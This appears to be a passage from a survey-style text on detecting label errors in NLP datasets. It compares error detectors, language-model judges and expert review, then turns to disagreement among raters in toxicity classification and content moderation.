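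However, a language model's labels may not follow the dataset's own rules. Without the CoNLL-2003 guidelines, a model may label "Japan" the football team as an organisation with high confidence, which makes the "location" label required by the guidelines look like an error. Including the guidelines in the prompt should help.

Relabelling can also reveal labels that people left out. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded what a sentence reveals about its speaker, and several labels could apply at once. They missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but a language model caught it. Annotators saw the model's answers only after making their own first judgements, so that the answers would not influence them. An expert then reviewed the disagreements. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) also uses language models to direct human reviewers to the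 most likely errors, in two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic.

A language model can also classify the fault in a question. Truong and colleagues gave a model a question, the official answer and several responses from other models. The model judged whether the question was valid and, if not, whether the fault lay in ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or the grading. It also gave a short justification for an expert to check. Unlike a low probability or a negative correlation, this output distinguishes ambiguity from other faults. Its value depends on whether the model can tell an ambiguous question from a wrong key, which human annotators also find difficult.

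### Judging a label by its reason

Judging a label together with a reason for it comes closest to how people separate errors from valid variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a sentence pair and all the explanations their annotators had written for it. Each model then estimated the probability that each explanation made sense for its label. A label's score was the average probability across its explanations, and they treated the labels with the lowest scores as the most likely errors.

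Unlike retagging and confident learning, this method can accept two competing labels if both have good reasons. But because it averages the scores of a label's explanations, it is stricter than the rule for human annotators, which accepts a label if at least one writer still accepts their own explanation for it. If the model scores a label's two explanations 0.9 and 0.1, the average is only 0.5, even though one of the explanations is good.

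Most finished datasets contain no explanations for their labels, so Zuo and colleagues had language models both write and score them. They asked the models for every distinct explanation they could find for each of the three labels. A label counts as an error if all its explanations score below a chosen threshold, so one good explanation is again enough to keep it.

This method is vulnerable because language models can find a reason for almost anything. The prompt allowed them to give no reason if a label had no reasonable justification, but three of the four models still wrote reasons for all three labels on essentially every pair. The human annotators had justified fewer than two on average. Separating valid labels from errors therefore depends almost entirely on the scoring step, where each model scores reasons that it or similar models wrote. A fluent defence of a wrong label may pass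 even when a human annotator would have found no reason to give.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Zuo and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and compared the surviving labels with the votes of 100 people on the same pairs. The match generally improved up to about 0.8, then worsened as the method began to discard valid labels. Someone with only one label per item has no such votes and would have to use a threshold from another dataset or have people check a sample.

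## How well the detectors tell errors from hard cases

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need a dataset in which they already know which labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues assembled nine such datasets, all in English, and ran their 18 methods on them. In three, they created the errors by replacing about 5% of the labels with different ones chosen at random. The other six contain mistakes people made while labelling. The last column gives the best average precision any scorer reached. A random ranking would have an average precision about equal to the share of wrong labels.

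| Dataset | Source of the errors | Labels counted as wrong | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel requests) | Random replacement | 4.8% | 0.98 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | Random replacement | 5.0% | 0.98 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | Random replacement | 4.9% | 0.50 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Crowdworkers confirmed a detector's flags | 2.0% | 0.35 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names) | Researchers corrected a detector's flags | 4.8% | 0.19 |
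| Tweets (parts of speech) | Two annotators disagreed | 11.8% | 0.42 |
| Three sets on companies, flights and currencies | Experts corrected crowdworkers | 4.1% to 23.8% | 0.68 to 0.70 |

ATIS sorts requests into 22 types, so a randomly chosen wrong label is usually implausible. People make more plausible mistakes, and the best scores on IMDb and CoNLL-2003 were far lower than on ATIS. For noisy image data, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 94% of its method's flags were right, compared with 85% for confident learning, averaged over 11 settings. At least some of that noise was artificial, so the figures may not hold for human mistakes.

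Even random errors can be difficult to find if the items are hard. SST has only two labels, positive and negative, so a wrong label is never absurd. Retagging flagged 19% of the labels, but about four in five of the flagged labels had not been changed. Klie and colleagues had checked by hand that the original labels were good, so most of the false alarms were presumably sentences that are hard for a model to classify.

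The study compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Over all nine datasets, retagging scored 0.49, label aggregation 0.48, ensembles of differently built models 0.45 and confident learning 0.39. Label aggregation runs one network many times with random parts switched off, then combines the predictions with Dawid and Skene's model as if they were separate annotators' votes. Confident learning was more cautious than retagging on some data. In the texts about flights, 92% of its flags were right, compared with 61% for retagging, but it found only 27% of the errors, while retagging found 73%.

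On the IMDb data, retagging had an F1 of 0.33. It flagged about 1,450 of the 24,799 reviews, including about 320 of the 499 known errors. A random sample of 1,450 reviews would contain about 29 known errors. Retagging therefore saves an inspector a lot of reading, but more than three quarters of its flags are false alarms.

Prediction margin and dropout uncertainty, which ignore the given label, did no better than chance on the randomly replaced labels. Item response theory flagged 91% of the labels in ATIS, and almost none were errors. But Klie and colleagues could give it only four to seven models per task, far fewer than the 60 to 80 Truong and colleagues recommend. Calibration significantly improved detection in only two of the 12 combinations of method and task that Klie and colleagues tried, though it might be expected to help with ambiguous items, on which networks are often overconfident.

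### What the test counted as an error

These scores are poor evidence about hard cases, because Klie and colleagues chose datasets for their high agreement between annotators. That choice makes it clearer which labels are wrong, but it also removes many of the items on which a detector could mistake a valid label for an error.

The tweets are an exception because Klie and colleagues counted a word as an error whenever its two annotators had tagged it differently. When Plank and colleagues had linguists judge such conflicts in newspaper text, only about 20% were errors and the rest were debatable. If tweets are similar, most of the "errors" in this dataset are hard cases.

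The detectors were good at finding words on which annotators disagree. Classification uncertainty, which ranks labels by how improbable they are under a model, had an average precision of 0.42 on the tweets and 0.17 on CoNLL-2003, both about 3.6 times what chance would give. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that this method finds such words about as well as it finds wrongly labelled names. A low probability under the model is therefore weak evidence that a label is wrong rather than just debatable.

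The lists of errors in IMDb and CoNLL-2003 have a different problem because they were made with the help of detectors. For IMDb, crowdworkers checked only the reviews that confident learning had flagged. Any error it missed still counts as a correct label, so finding it counts as a false alarm. For CoNLL-2003, Reiss et al. corrected the labels their ensemble of 17 simple models had flagged. In Klie and colleagues' test, the same kind of ensemble found 65% of the clear errors that most other methods missed, and no other method found more than 17%. Part of this lead must come from testing the ensemble on errors it had helped to identify.

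### Why inconsistencies are harder to find

Klie and colleagues also went through 293 corrected labels in CoNLL-2003 to see which kinds of error the methods had found. They called an error easy if at least eight of 16 methods detected it, medium if at least four did, and hard otherwise. There were 50 easy errors, 78 medium and 165 hard. Inconsistencies, mostly sports teams labelled sometimes as locations and sometimes as organisations, made up about half of the easy group and about three quarters of the hard group.

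This is because most of these methods depend on a model trained on the same labels. A single city labelled "person" stands out, but if half of the national teams are labelled as locations and half as organisations, the model learns that both labels are normal for a team, and neither looks suspicious. In the medium group, classification uncertainty found 94% of the clear errors but only 36% of the inconsistencies.

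Label entropy, which is based on how many different labels the same phrase has received, showed the opposite pattern, finding 63% of the medium inconsistencies and none of the medium errors. Klie and colleagues had modified it so that a phrase's most common label is never flagged, so it can find an inconsistency only if the correct label is in the majority. No method found more than 14% of the hard inconsistencies.

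Some of these missed inconsistencies may not be errors, because Reiss et al. had changed the rule for national teams. A detector that did not flag "Japan" labelled as a location was right by the original guidelines, but the test counts that as a miss. A few corrections were plainly wrong, such as one that relabelled the United Nations from organisation to location.

### A test with errors and valid variation

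Weber-Genzel and colleagues built their NLI dataset partly to test whether detectors can find errors among valid labels on the same item. The detectors had to rank the 878 different labels that the four annotators had given to 500 sentence pairs. An ideal ranking would start with the 129 labels that were no longer accepted by any of the annotators who had given them.

| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
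|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.147 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5's scores for the explanations | 0.176 | 21 |
| Metadata archaeology | 0.177 | 18 |
| Data maps (average confidence) | 0.228 | 24 |
| GPT-4's scores for the explanations | 0.313 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 0.325 | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 0.408 | 42 |
| How often the other annotators approved its explanations | 0.465 | 47 |
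| How many annotators chose it, with ties broken by data maps | 0.504 | Not reported |

Only the GPT models and the other annotators had the explanations, so the table doesn't show whether GPT-4 beat the data maps because it was better at judging labels or because it had more information. The votes of 100 crowdworkers were less useful than the labels of four trained annotators, but those four annotators also decided what counted as an error.

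Simple counts do well partly because of how errors are defined, which makes a label that only one person chose much more likely to count as an error. This helps the method that counts how many annotators chose each label. It also helps the method that adds up approvals from other annotators, because a label with four explanations can collect 12 approvals and a label with one can collect only three. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues averaged the approvals per explanation instead, average precision fell from 0.465 to 0.422.

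Counts alone leave many ties, since every label has between one and four supporters. Breaking the ties with data maps raised average precision from 0.408 to 0.504, while GPT-4's scores raised it only to 0.474, even though GPT-4 did much better than data maps when each was used alone. Data maps probably helped more because they were almost unrelated to the human judgements and so added more new information, whereas GPT-4's scores resembled those judgements. This approach needs counts, which a finished dataset with one gold label per item doesn't have.

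### Which labels reached the top 100

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sorted each method's 100 most suspicious labels into errors, valid labels on pairs with several valid labels, and valid labels on pairs with only one valid label. Labels of the last kind made up at most 11 of the 100 for the GPT models and the rankings based on human judgements, and between about 18 and 30 for data maps and metadata archaeology.

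By subtraction, the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked most suspicious contained 46 errors and between 43 and 54 valid labels on pairs that had more than one. Ranking labels by other annotators' approvals gave similar results. So even in the best rankings whose contents Weber-Genzel and colleagues report, at least four in ten of the most suspicious labels were legitimate answers to hard items.

The 500 pairs had 749 valid labels in total. If nearly every pair had at least one, 100 labels drawn at random would include about 15 errors, 43 to 57 valid labels on pairs with several (the hard items), and 29 to 43 on pairs with only one (the clear-cut items). Compared with such a draw, GPT-4's top 100 had errors in place of most of the clear-cut labels, but about as many valid labels on hard items. GPT-4 could therefore tell errors from obviously correct labels much better than from legitimate minority answers.

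### Hard for models and hard for people

The clear-cut labels in the data maps' top 100 suggest that items can be hard for a model without being hard for people. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested this in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* by training 29 language models on NLI data, 24 of them small and five with about a billion parameters. They calculated nine measures of how hard each ChaosNLI pair was for the models, including how unsure the models were, how many of them got the pair wrong and how slowly they learned to get such pairs right. They compared these measures with how divided the 100 human votes on each pair were.

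The table gives rank correlations with the entropy of the human votes. A correlation of 1 would mean that models and people ranked the pairs in the same order of difficulty.

| Measure | Stanford pairs, small models | Stanford pairs, larger models | MNLI pairs, small models | MNLI pairs, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the reference label during training (as in data maps) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
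| Models' average uncertainty after training | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Share of models that got the pair wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The measures based on the reference label correlated with one another at 0.9 or more on the Stanford pairs, so they largely measured the same thing, but it was mostly not human disagreement. They matched human disagreement least well on the MNLI pairs, from which Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew their data. This may be why data maps ranked many clear-cut labels there as suspicious.

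ChaosNLI contains only pairs that had already divided annotators, and correlations are usually lower when the easy items are missing. Mickus and colleagues also didn't tune each model for the task, and better models might match people more closely. But on a sentiment dataset that wasn't limited to divisive items, the correlations were no higher than 0.23, even for models the researchers had trained to predict how annotators' votes would split.

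Mickus and colleagues also found that models often agree overwhelmingly on items that divide people. This weakens the argument that some models in an ensemble will choose each valid label and so protect hard cases. If nearly all the models choose "adjective" for "visiting", the valid label "verb" will look like a mistake.

### Language models that supply the reasons

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do. Few later studies have repeated the test. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that used the same dataset. The competition included only the labels and explanations from the first round, not the later judgements that identify errors.

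Zuo and colleagues repeated it in 2025 with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. In their procedure, EVADE, the models score reasons they generated themselves, without the annotators' explanations, which makes detection harder. Zuo and colleagues tried three versions of the scoring step, in which a model was given one of its reasons at a time, all of its reasons for a sentence pair together, or the reasons from all four models together, about 42 per pair.

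The best result was an average precision of 0.268, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model when given all four models' reasons. This is slightly better than data maps (0.228) and worse than GPT-4 with human explanations (0.313). The larger Qwen model reached 0.188 at most, and the two small models scored between 0.136 and 0.164, close to chance. Zuo and colleagues write that scoring one reason at a time consistently ranked errors best, but for the large Llama model it was the worst of the three versions, at 0.184.

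The EVADE paper argues that a ranking understates how well its method works and that training a model on the cleaned labels is a better test. It compares the votes of 100 people with the predictions of small language models trained entirely on labels from EVADE. In the best case, the average distance from the votes was 0.072, compared with 0.170 after training on the human annotators' original labels.

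The distance measure favours cautious predictions, so this result is weaker evidence for the language models than it appears. Before the scoring step, three of the four models had defended all three labels on every pair, so the training data gave all three labels equal probability on every pair. A small model trained on these uninformative labels still came closer to the votes (0.118) than one trained on the human labels, because its predictions were never very wrong.

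Zuo and colleagues' other measure, a weighted F1 for predicting the right labels, is more informative here. It was 0.45 with the uninformative labels, 0.62 after the large Llama model removed the labels it scored lowest, and 0.58 with the human labels. The model's scores therefore contain information about which labels people choose. But a method can also improve its F1 by discarding valid but unpopular labels, so the result doesn't show that the discarded labels were errors.

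### Flags that experts checked

In most recent studies of language models as detectors, researchers run the model on an existing dataset whose errors aren't already known, then ask experts to judge the labels that don't match the model's. Until experts have judged a mismatch, either the label or the model could be wrong, as *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) notes about labels for chest scans.

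Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets that record whether one text is consistent with another. Two of the researchers judged every item on which the combined language models disagreed with the label, without seeing the label or the models' answer. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Share of disputes confirmed |
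|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Flags were more reliable when the models were more confident. When the models were more than 95% sure of a different label, the experts found the dataset wrong in over two thirds of cases. Up to a third of these most confident flags were still on correct labels.

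The two experts also found many of the disputed items hard. They agreed on 76% of the items (kappa 0.49) before discussing them and on 93% afterwards. The analysis then gave each item a single gold label, with no category for items on which both labels were defensible, so the confirmed errors may include some of these.

Experts confirm more flags when a calculation can settle the answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc, a benchmark in which models compute medical scores from patients' notes. Five copies of a language-model agent checked each of 1,047 test labels, and in 279 cases at least four copies flagged the label as suspicious. Physicians completed seven reviews and agreed each time that there was an error. But with so few reviews, they would still confirm all seven about one time in 20 if only 65% of the flags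 were right.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a method that checks translations of mathematical statements into formal language by testing them numerically instead of relying on a language model's opinion. In one dataset, it flagged 41 statements labelled "correct", and experts found real defects in all of them. In another, it flagged 12 and experts confirmed eight. The four false alarms came from mistakes in connecting the checker to the project's data. The method also accepted three statements labelled "incorrect" in the first dataset, and on review all three had either an ambiguous source or a wrong label.

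The confirmation rates range from 28% to 100%, and the type of task seems to explain much of the difference. A numerical counterexample shows an expert that a label is wrong however the statement is read. But whether a summary is faithful to its source can depend on how strictly one reads it, so a confident flag may reflect one of two reasonable standards.

### Mistakes that the detector shares

All of these methods rely on a conflict between a label and some other judgement, so they can't detect an error when the model makes the same mistake as the annotators.

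Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, describe a large-scale case of this. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco companies' archives, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and advertisement. Some pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online. These belong to no category, but most are labelled "advertisement". The test set has 54 such pages, 43 with that label and 11 with others. Larson and Leach trained 45 models on the original labels, and all of them predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages.

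Retagging with any of these models would flag the 11 pages with other labels and pass the 43 "advertisements", although all 54 labels are wrong. An inspector who trusted the predictions would then change the 11 to "advertisement", giving all 54 pages the same wrong label. Cross-validation doesn't help, because the same mistake occurs in every part of the data. Larson and Leach report that a model trained on such labels is confident about the wrong ones, so confident learning could not replace human review. They and seven student volunteers needed about two years to check every page by hand.

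Using weaker models is one possible remedy. Reiss et al. used simple models because they feared that strong ones would learn the annotators' mistakes. Klie and colleagues found some support for this, as models with low recall often helped retagging find more errors in labels for names and parts of speech. But those models' predictions also differed from many correct labels, and more accurate models were generally better detectors. Even a weak model would probably learn a mistake as regular as the one about missing images.

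A large language model that never trained on the dataset has a better chance of telling errors from hard cases. But popular datasets are often on the internet, and Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised a dataset tends to repeat its errors. Language models may also misread text in the same ways people do. If a model, like 97 of 100 crowdworkers, overlooks the words "said the report" in a hypothesis, it will confirm their label.

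Studies that check only the flagged labels can't show how often this happens. Nahum and colleagues assumed that a label was correct whenever the models agreed with it, so their results count any mistake the models shared with the annotators as a correct label. From the seven reviews by physicians and the 41 mathematical statements, we can likewise learn how many flags were right, but not how many errors the detectors missed.

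Experts could estimate how many errors a detector missed by checking a random sample of the labels it passed. If they checked 300 and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed labels were wrong. This works only if the experts can recognise errors that the annotators and the model missed. For example, experts who can't tell a sidewinder from a horned viper would also approve a label that confuses the two.

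## What users of social platforms count as a system's error

No expert can settle whether a comment offends the people who read it in the way that one can settle whether a snake is a sidewinder. Social platforms have to judge enormous numbers of comments, and many use toxicity classifiers, which predict whether a comment is insulting, hateful or threatening. These classifiers do very well on tests. The best published model has a ROC AUC of 0.95 on a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops moderation tools. ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet audits and many publicised mistakes suggest that such systems do much worse in practice.

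Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, argue that the tests are partly to blame. Suppose three of five people rate the comment "Whatever you say, boss" as toxic. The gold label is then "toxic", and a classifier that gives this answer is marked correct, although the other two people think it is wrong. If every comment in a test set split raters this way, a classifier that always followed the majority would score 100% while disagreeing with two of the five raters on each one.

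### Finding the stable opinions

One of the two dissenters may have clicked the wrong button, so counting every dissenting label as an objection would exaggerate the problem. Gordon and colleagues therefore compare the classifier with each annotator's primary label, the label that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers.

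The first step is to estimate p, the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. With two possible labels, somebody who rates a comment twice gives different answers only if exactly one of them is a flip of this kind. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Ideally, every annotator would rate every comment several times. Almost no datasets have such labels, so Gordon and colleagues pool comments whose votes split in similar proportions. Jigsaw's data include about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments with votes split about 60 to 40, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.177.

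The second step corrects the votes. If a share s of the raters chose a label, and there are K possible labels, the estimated share of people whose primary label it is comes to

s* = max(s − p/(K − 1), 0) / (1 − Kp/(K − 1))

For the comment with three "toxic" votes out of five, this is (0.6 − 0.177) / (1 − 0.354), or about 0.655. Of 100 labels, about 54 would be "toxic" labels that reflect a stable opinion, and 6 would be "toxic" labels from people who would usually choose "not toxic". Another 28 would be "not toxic" labels that reflect a stable opinion, and 12 would be "not toxic" labels from people who would usually choose "toxic". A classifier that labels the comment "toxic" therefore agrees with about 66% of people, rather than the 60% in the raw votes, and about a third still disagree with it.

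The method estimates only these shares and doesn't identify which of the five labels were flips. In the last two steps, it draws at least ten new labels per comment at random from the corrected shares and scores the classifier's single answer against each.

The correction can erase a small minority's view. At the average flip rate in Jigsaw's data, 12.2%, a single "toxic" label among ten gives a negative number. The formula replaces this with zero, which implies that nobody really finds the comment toxic. Flip rates are probably lower on comments that nearly everyone sees the same way. At 5%, the formula would keep a little over half of the dissent.

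For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues train a model, of the kind used to recommend films, to predict each annotator's label from the labels of similar annotators. They use the model's error rate as p. This method counts unusual but stable opinions as flips, because the model can't predict them. On Jigsaw's data, it gives an average flip rate of 16.3%.

### How far the scores fall

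Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary classifier, the oracle, which always gives the majority's answer. It scores perfectly on every task by the usual test.

| Task | Measure | Against all labels as given | Against primary labels | How they estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | ROC AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 | Repeated labels |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% | Prediction model |
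| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated labels |
| Which meaning a word has | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% | Prediction model |
| Objects in small photographs | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% | Prediction model |

The paper's headline result is that performance on toxic comments falls from 0.95 to 0.73. These scores come from different classifiers, since 0.95 is a real model's score on gold labels and 0.73 is the oracle's score on primary labels. But the fall is just as large for a single model that Gordon and colleagues trained using a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 on gold labels and 0.726 on primary labels.

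When most people call a comment toxic, about 77% of primary labels agree, which is the oracle's precision on this task. Its recall is only 49%, so about half of all stable "toxic" judgements concern comments that most raters consider harmless. A platform that always followed the majority would leave those comments up.

The result depends on how one estimates the flips. Estimating them with the prediction model instead of repeated labels gives the oracle a ROC AUC of 0.81 on toxic comments. Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could reach, which is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier orders comments, so a model that ranked them by the share of people who find them toxic would beat an oracle that only answers yes or no.

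They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had rated the same Jigsaw comment at least three times, taking that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Then they kept one label per person at random and applied the correction. It closed 27% of the gap between the accuracy score and the score on the known primary labels, and 36% of the gap for ROC AUC.

### When a stable opinion is a mistake

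The method assumes that flips are independent and equally likely for all annotators and comments in a pool. If people recognise a repeated comment and copy their earlier answer, the method underestimates flips and overestimates lasting disagreement. It also assumes that the annotators resemble the platform's users, and that a user accepts only one answer. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wavers over a comment might accept either decision, in which case counting one as an error is too harsh.

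A more serious problem is that having the same people label a comment again won't reveal a misunderstanding they repeat. If the two people who rated "Whatever you say, boss" as not toxic miss the sarcasm every time, the classifier's toxic rating is counted as an error.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Those two people would probably object if a platform removed the comment, so the score is a reasonable forecast of how many users will disagree with a decision. It is a poor measure of how often the classifier is wrong, because it removes only the mistakes that people wouldn't repeat.

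### Backgrounds and experiences

Raters' disagreements are often related to their backgrounds. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings from 17,280 people in the United States, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. The researchers had deliberately picked many contested comments, so raters would agree more often on ordinary conversations.

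The odds that a participant called a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ people as for otherwise similar participants. If others called a comment toxic 20% of the time, LGBTQ+ participants would do so about 29% of the time. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it wasn't, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic comments. For people who had only witnessed such comments, the odds were 0.78 times as high. Men and women did not differ significantly.

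Some of these differences may still involve mistakes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ participants may notice hostile language that others miss. If so, some of the "not toxic" ratings come from people who didn't understand the comment, and the groups disagree partly because they differ in knowledge.

The study also tested Perspective, Jigsaw's widely used toxicity classifier, which will shut down on 31 December 2026 according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. When Perspective rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Choosing a separate cut-off for each person improved accuracy by 86% on average. Choosing one for each demographic group improved it by only 22%, evidently because people in the same group differ a great deal.

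People can also call a comment toxic without wanting a platform to remove it. Thirty per cent of Kumar and colleagues' participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw, and some of them had rated a comment "extremely toxic". If a classifier predicts that rating correctly and the platform removes the comment, they will still regard the removal as a mistake.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed the removal judgements in the same data. For identical comments, the estimated chance of wanting removal was 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic participants, all higher than for White participants. It was 33% for women and 30% for men. Women and Asian participants wanted more removals than others did, without seeing more toxicity.

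Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators and measured how much each team would reduce the toxicity that different groups of users perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users saw the smallest reductions even when teams matched the US population.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Most comments had only about five raters, so the person who judged that a comment should be removed may also have supplied one of their own group's toxicity ratings for it. That would make a group look better protected by its own members even if all groups had the same standards. The results were similar when several moderators voted on each comment, but that version used estimated votes for comments that people hadn't rated. The measure also counts only the toxicity that a team removes,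 so a team that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

### Agreeing with the outcome

People's opinion of a moderation system depends heavily on whether they like its decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 US Facebook users four decisions each about real posts, nearly all picked because they divided opinion. The researchers chose at random whether a post had supposedly stayed up or come down, and varied who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions about the decision-maker, such as whether it was fair and whether Facebook should keep using it. The answers added up to a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

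Participants who fully agreed with a decision gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who fully disagreed. Who made the decision mattered much less. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries, and the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. One step on the five-point agreement scale therefore corresponded to about the same difference in score as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel.

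One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with the decision, which is almost the same as asking whether they agreed with it. That inflates the effect of agreement, but Pan and colleagues found consistent results when they analysed the five questions separately. The experiment used contested posts, and agreement might matter less for routine ones.

The outcomes in the experiment were random, so no decision-maker was more accurate than another. But participants trusted a decision-maker less when they disliked the outcome. A user's complaint that "the algorithm got it wrong" may therefore reflect dislike of the outcome more than the algorithm's accuracy.

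### Three different complaints

A user who says that a platform made a mistake may mean one of three things:

| Complaint | Example | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The system broke its own rule | A filter for a banned topic removes a comment about something else | Anyone who reads the rule and the comment |
| The rule is wrong | The comment is about the banned topic, but the user thinks the topic should be allowed | Whoever has the authority to change the rule |
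| The case is borderline | Moderators can't tell whether a comment is sincere or trolling | Possibly nobody, though more context may help |

The first and third complaints both appear in the moderation records of 24 Reddit communities. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve posts and comments there, and found that 13.5% belonged to cases in which moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions. The communities had chosen to publish their records, and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects, so the rate may be different elsewhere.

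Many of these disputes began with a crude filter. One community had banned transgender topics, and its filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes the letters "tren". Another filter removed a joke in which a European called himself a "europoor". Human moderators commonly reversed such removals. Automated removals account for a large share of the disputes, but the exact share is unclear. Alipour and colleagues report that 87% of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a human, but also that only 46% of the disputed decisions came from cases involving a bot.

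Cases in which humans overruled a bot were mostly clear from the text. The best of six language models matched the final decision almost as well on these (an F1 of 0.59) as on undisputed cases that only humans had handled (0.61). Its score fell to 0.51 when human moderators disagreed with each other. Trolling was also a more common reason for removal in disputed cases than in undisputed ones. The models were much weaker than today's best and saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, which often shows whether somebody is trolling. The gap still suggests that when humans reverse a bot's decision, the bot has usually made a plain error, while disputes between humans are more often hard cases.

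An undisputed decision can also be wrong. In some political communities, filters removed comments containing the word "idiot", including one whose author was "scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators rarely reversed the removals. Alipour and colleagues treat the last decision in each case as correct, so they count a mistaken removal as correct if nobody reviewed it.

Platforms' own statistics cover mainly the first complaint. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a mistake as the removal of content that did not violate the company's rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram was wrongly removed in that quarter. That share is small because Meta removes less than 1% of content. Among the removals themselves, up to 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram were mistakes by Meta's own standards.

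If a user objects to the rule itself, Meta counts the removal as correct. These figures also leave out violating posts that stayed up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a drop of more than 75% in US enforcement mistakes since the company began trying to remove less, and a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook caused by changes Meta had made.

Users may not know which complaint they have. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), which examines Arabic posts that Facebook removed, notes that people form their own, possibly false, theories of how moderation works. Somebody whose post disappears without an explanation can't tell whether a filter misfired or a rule prohibits the post. The disagreement deconvolution doesn't separate the complaints either, because it counts every stable disagreement against the classifier, whatever the reason.

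### One enforceable standard

Platforms have good reasons to apply one standard to everyone. A public post is either up or down, so a platform can't follow all five raters when they disagree. Personal cut-offs like those Kumar and colleagues tested can hide a comment from one reader and show it to another, but they don't settle whether it should be on the site at all. A written rule also tells people in advance what they may post and gives them a basis for appeal. Without a written rule, nobody could show that removing the "entrenched" comment was a mistake.

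*Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tests commercial moderation tools, cites evidence that applying policies consistently increases trust. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hateful posts showed that detailed guidelines make consistency easier. Users don't necessarily want their peers to decide. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

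Even a single standard reflects particular people's views. If a rule prohibits "hateful" comments without defining the word, the reviewers' understanding of it becomes the policy. A classifier trained on majority votes learns the views of whichever group supplied most of the labels, even if the platform never chose that group deliberately.

### Choosing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that choice explicit. It presents a system that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to. A moderator sets the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, with a third of the seats for Black jurors. The system finds annotators who fit, predicts their ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries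 of the same make-up, takes the median of their averages and labels the comment toxic if that median is 1 or more.

The system's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. Predicting from an annotator's groups alone reduced the error to 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual, though some of that gain may reflect how strictly each person uses the scale. The error for Black annotators, for whom the standard classifier was least accurate, fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

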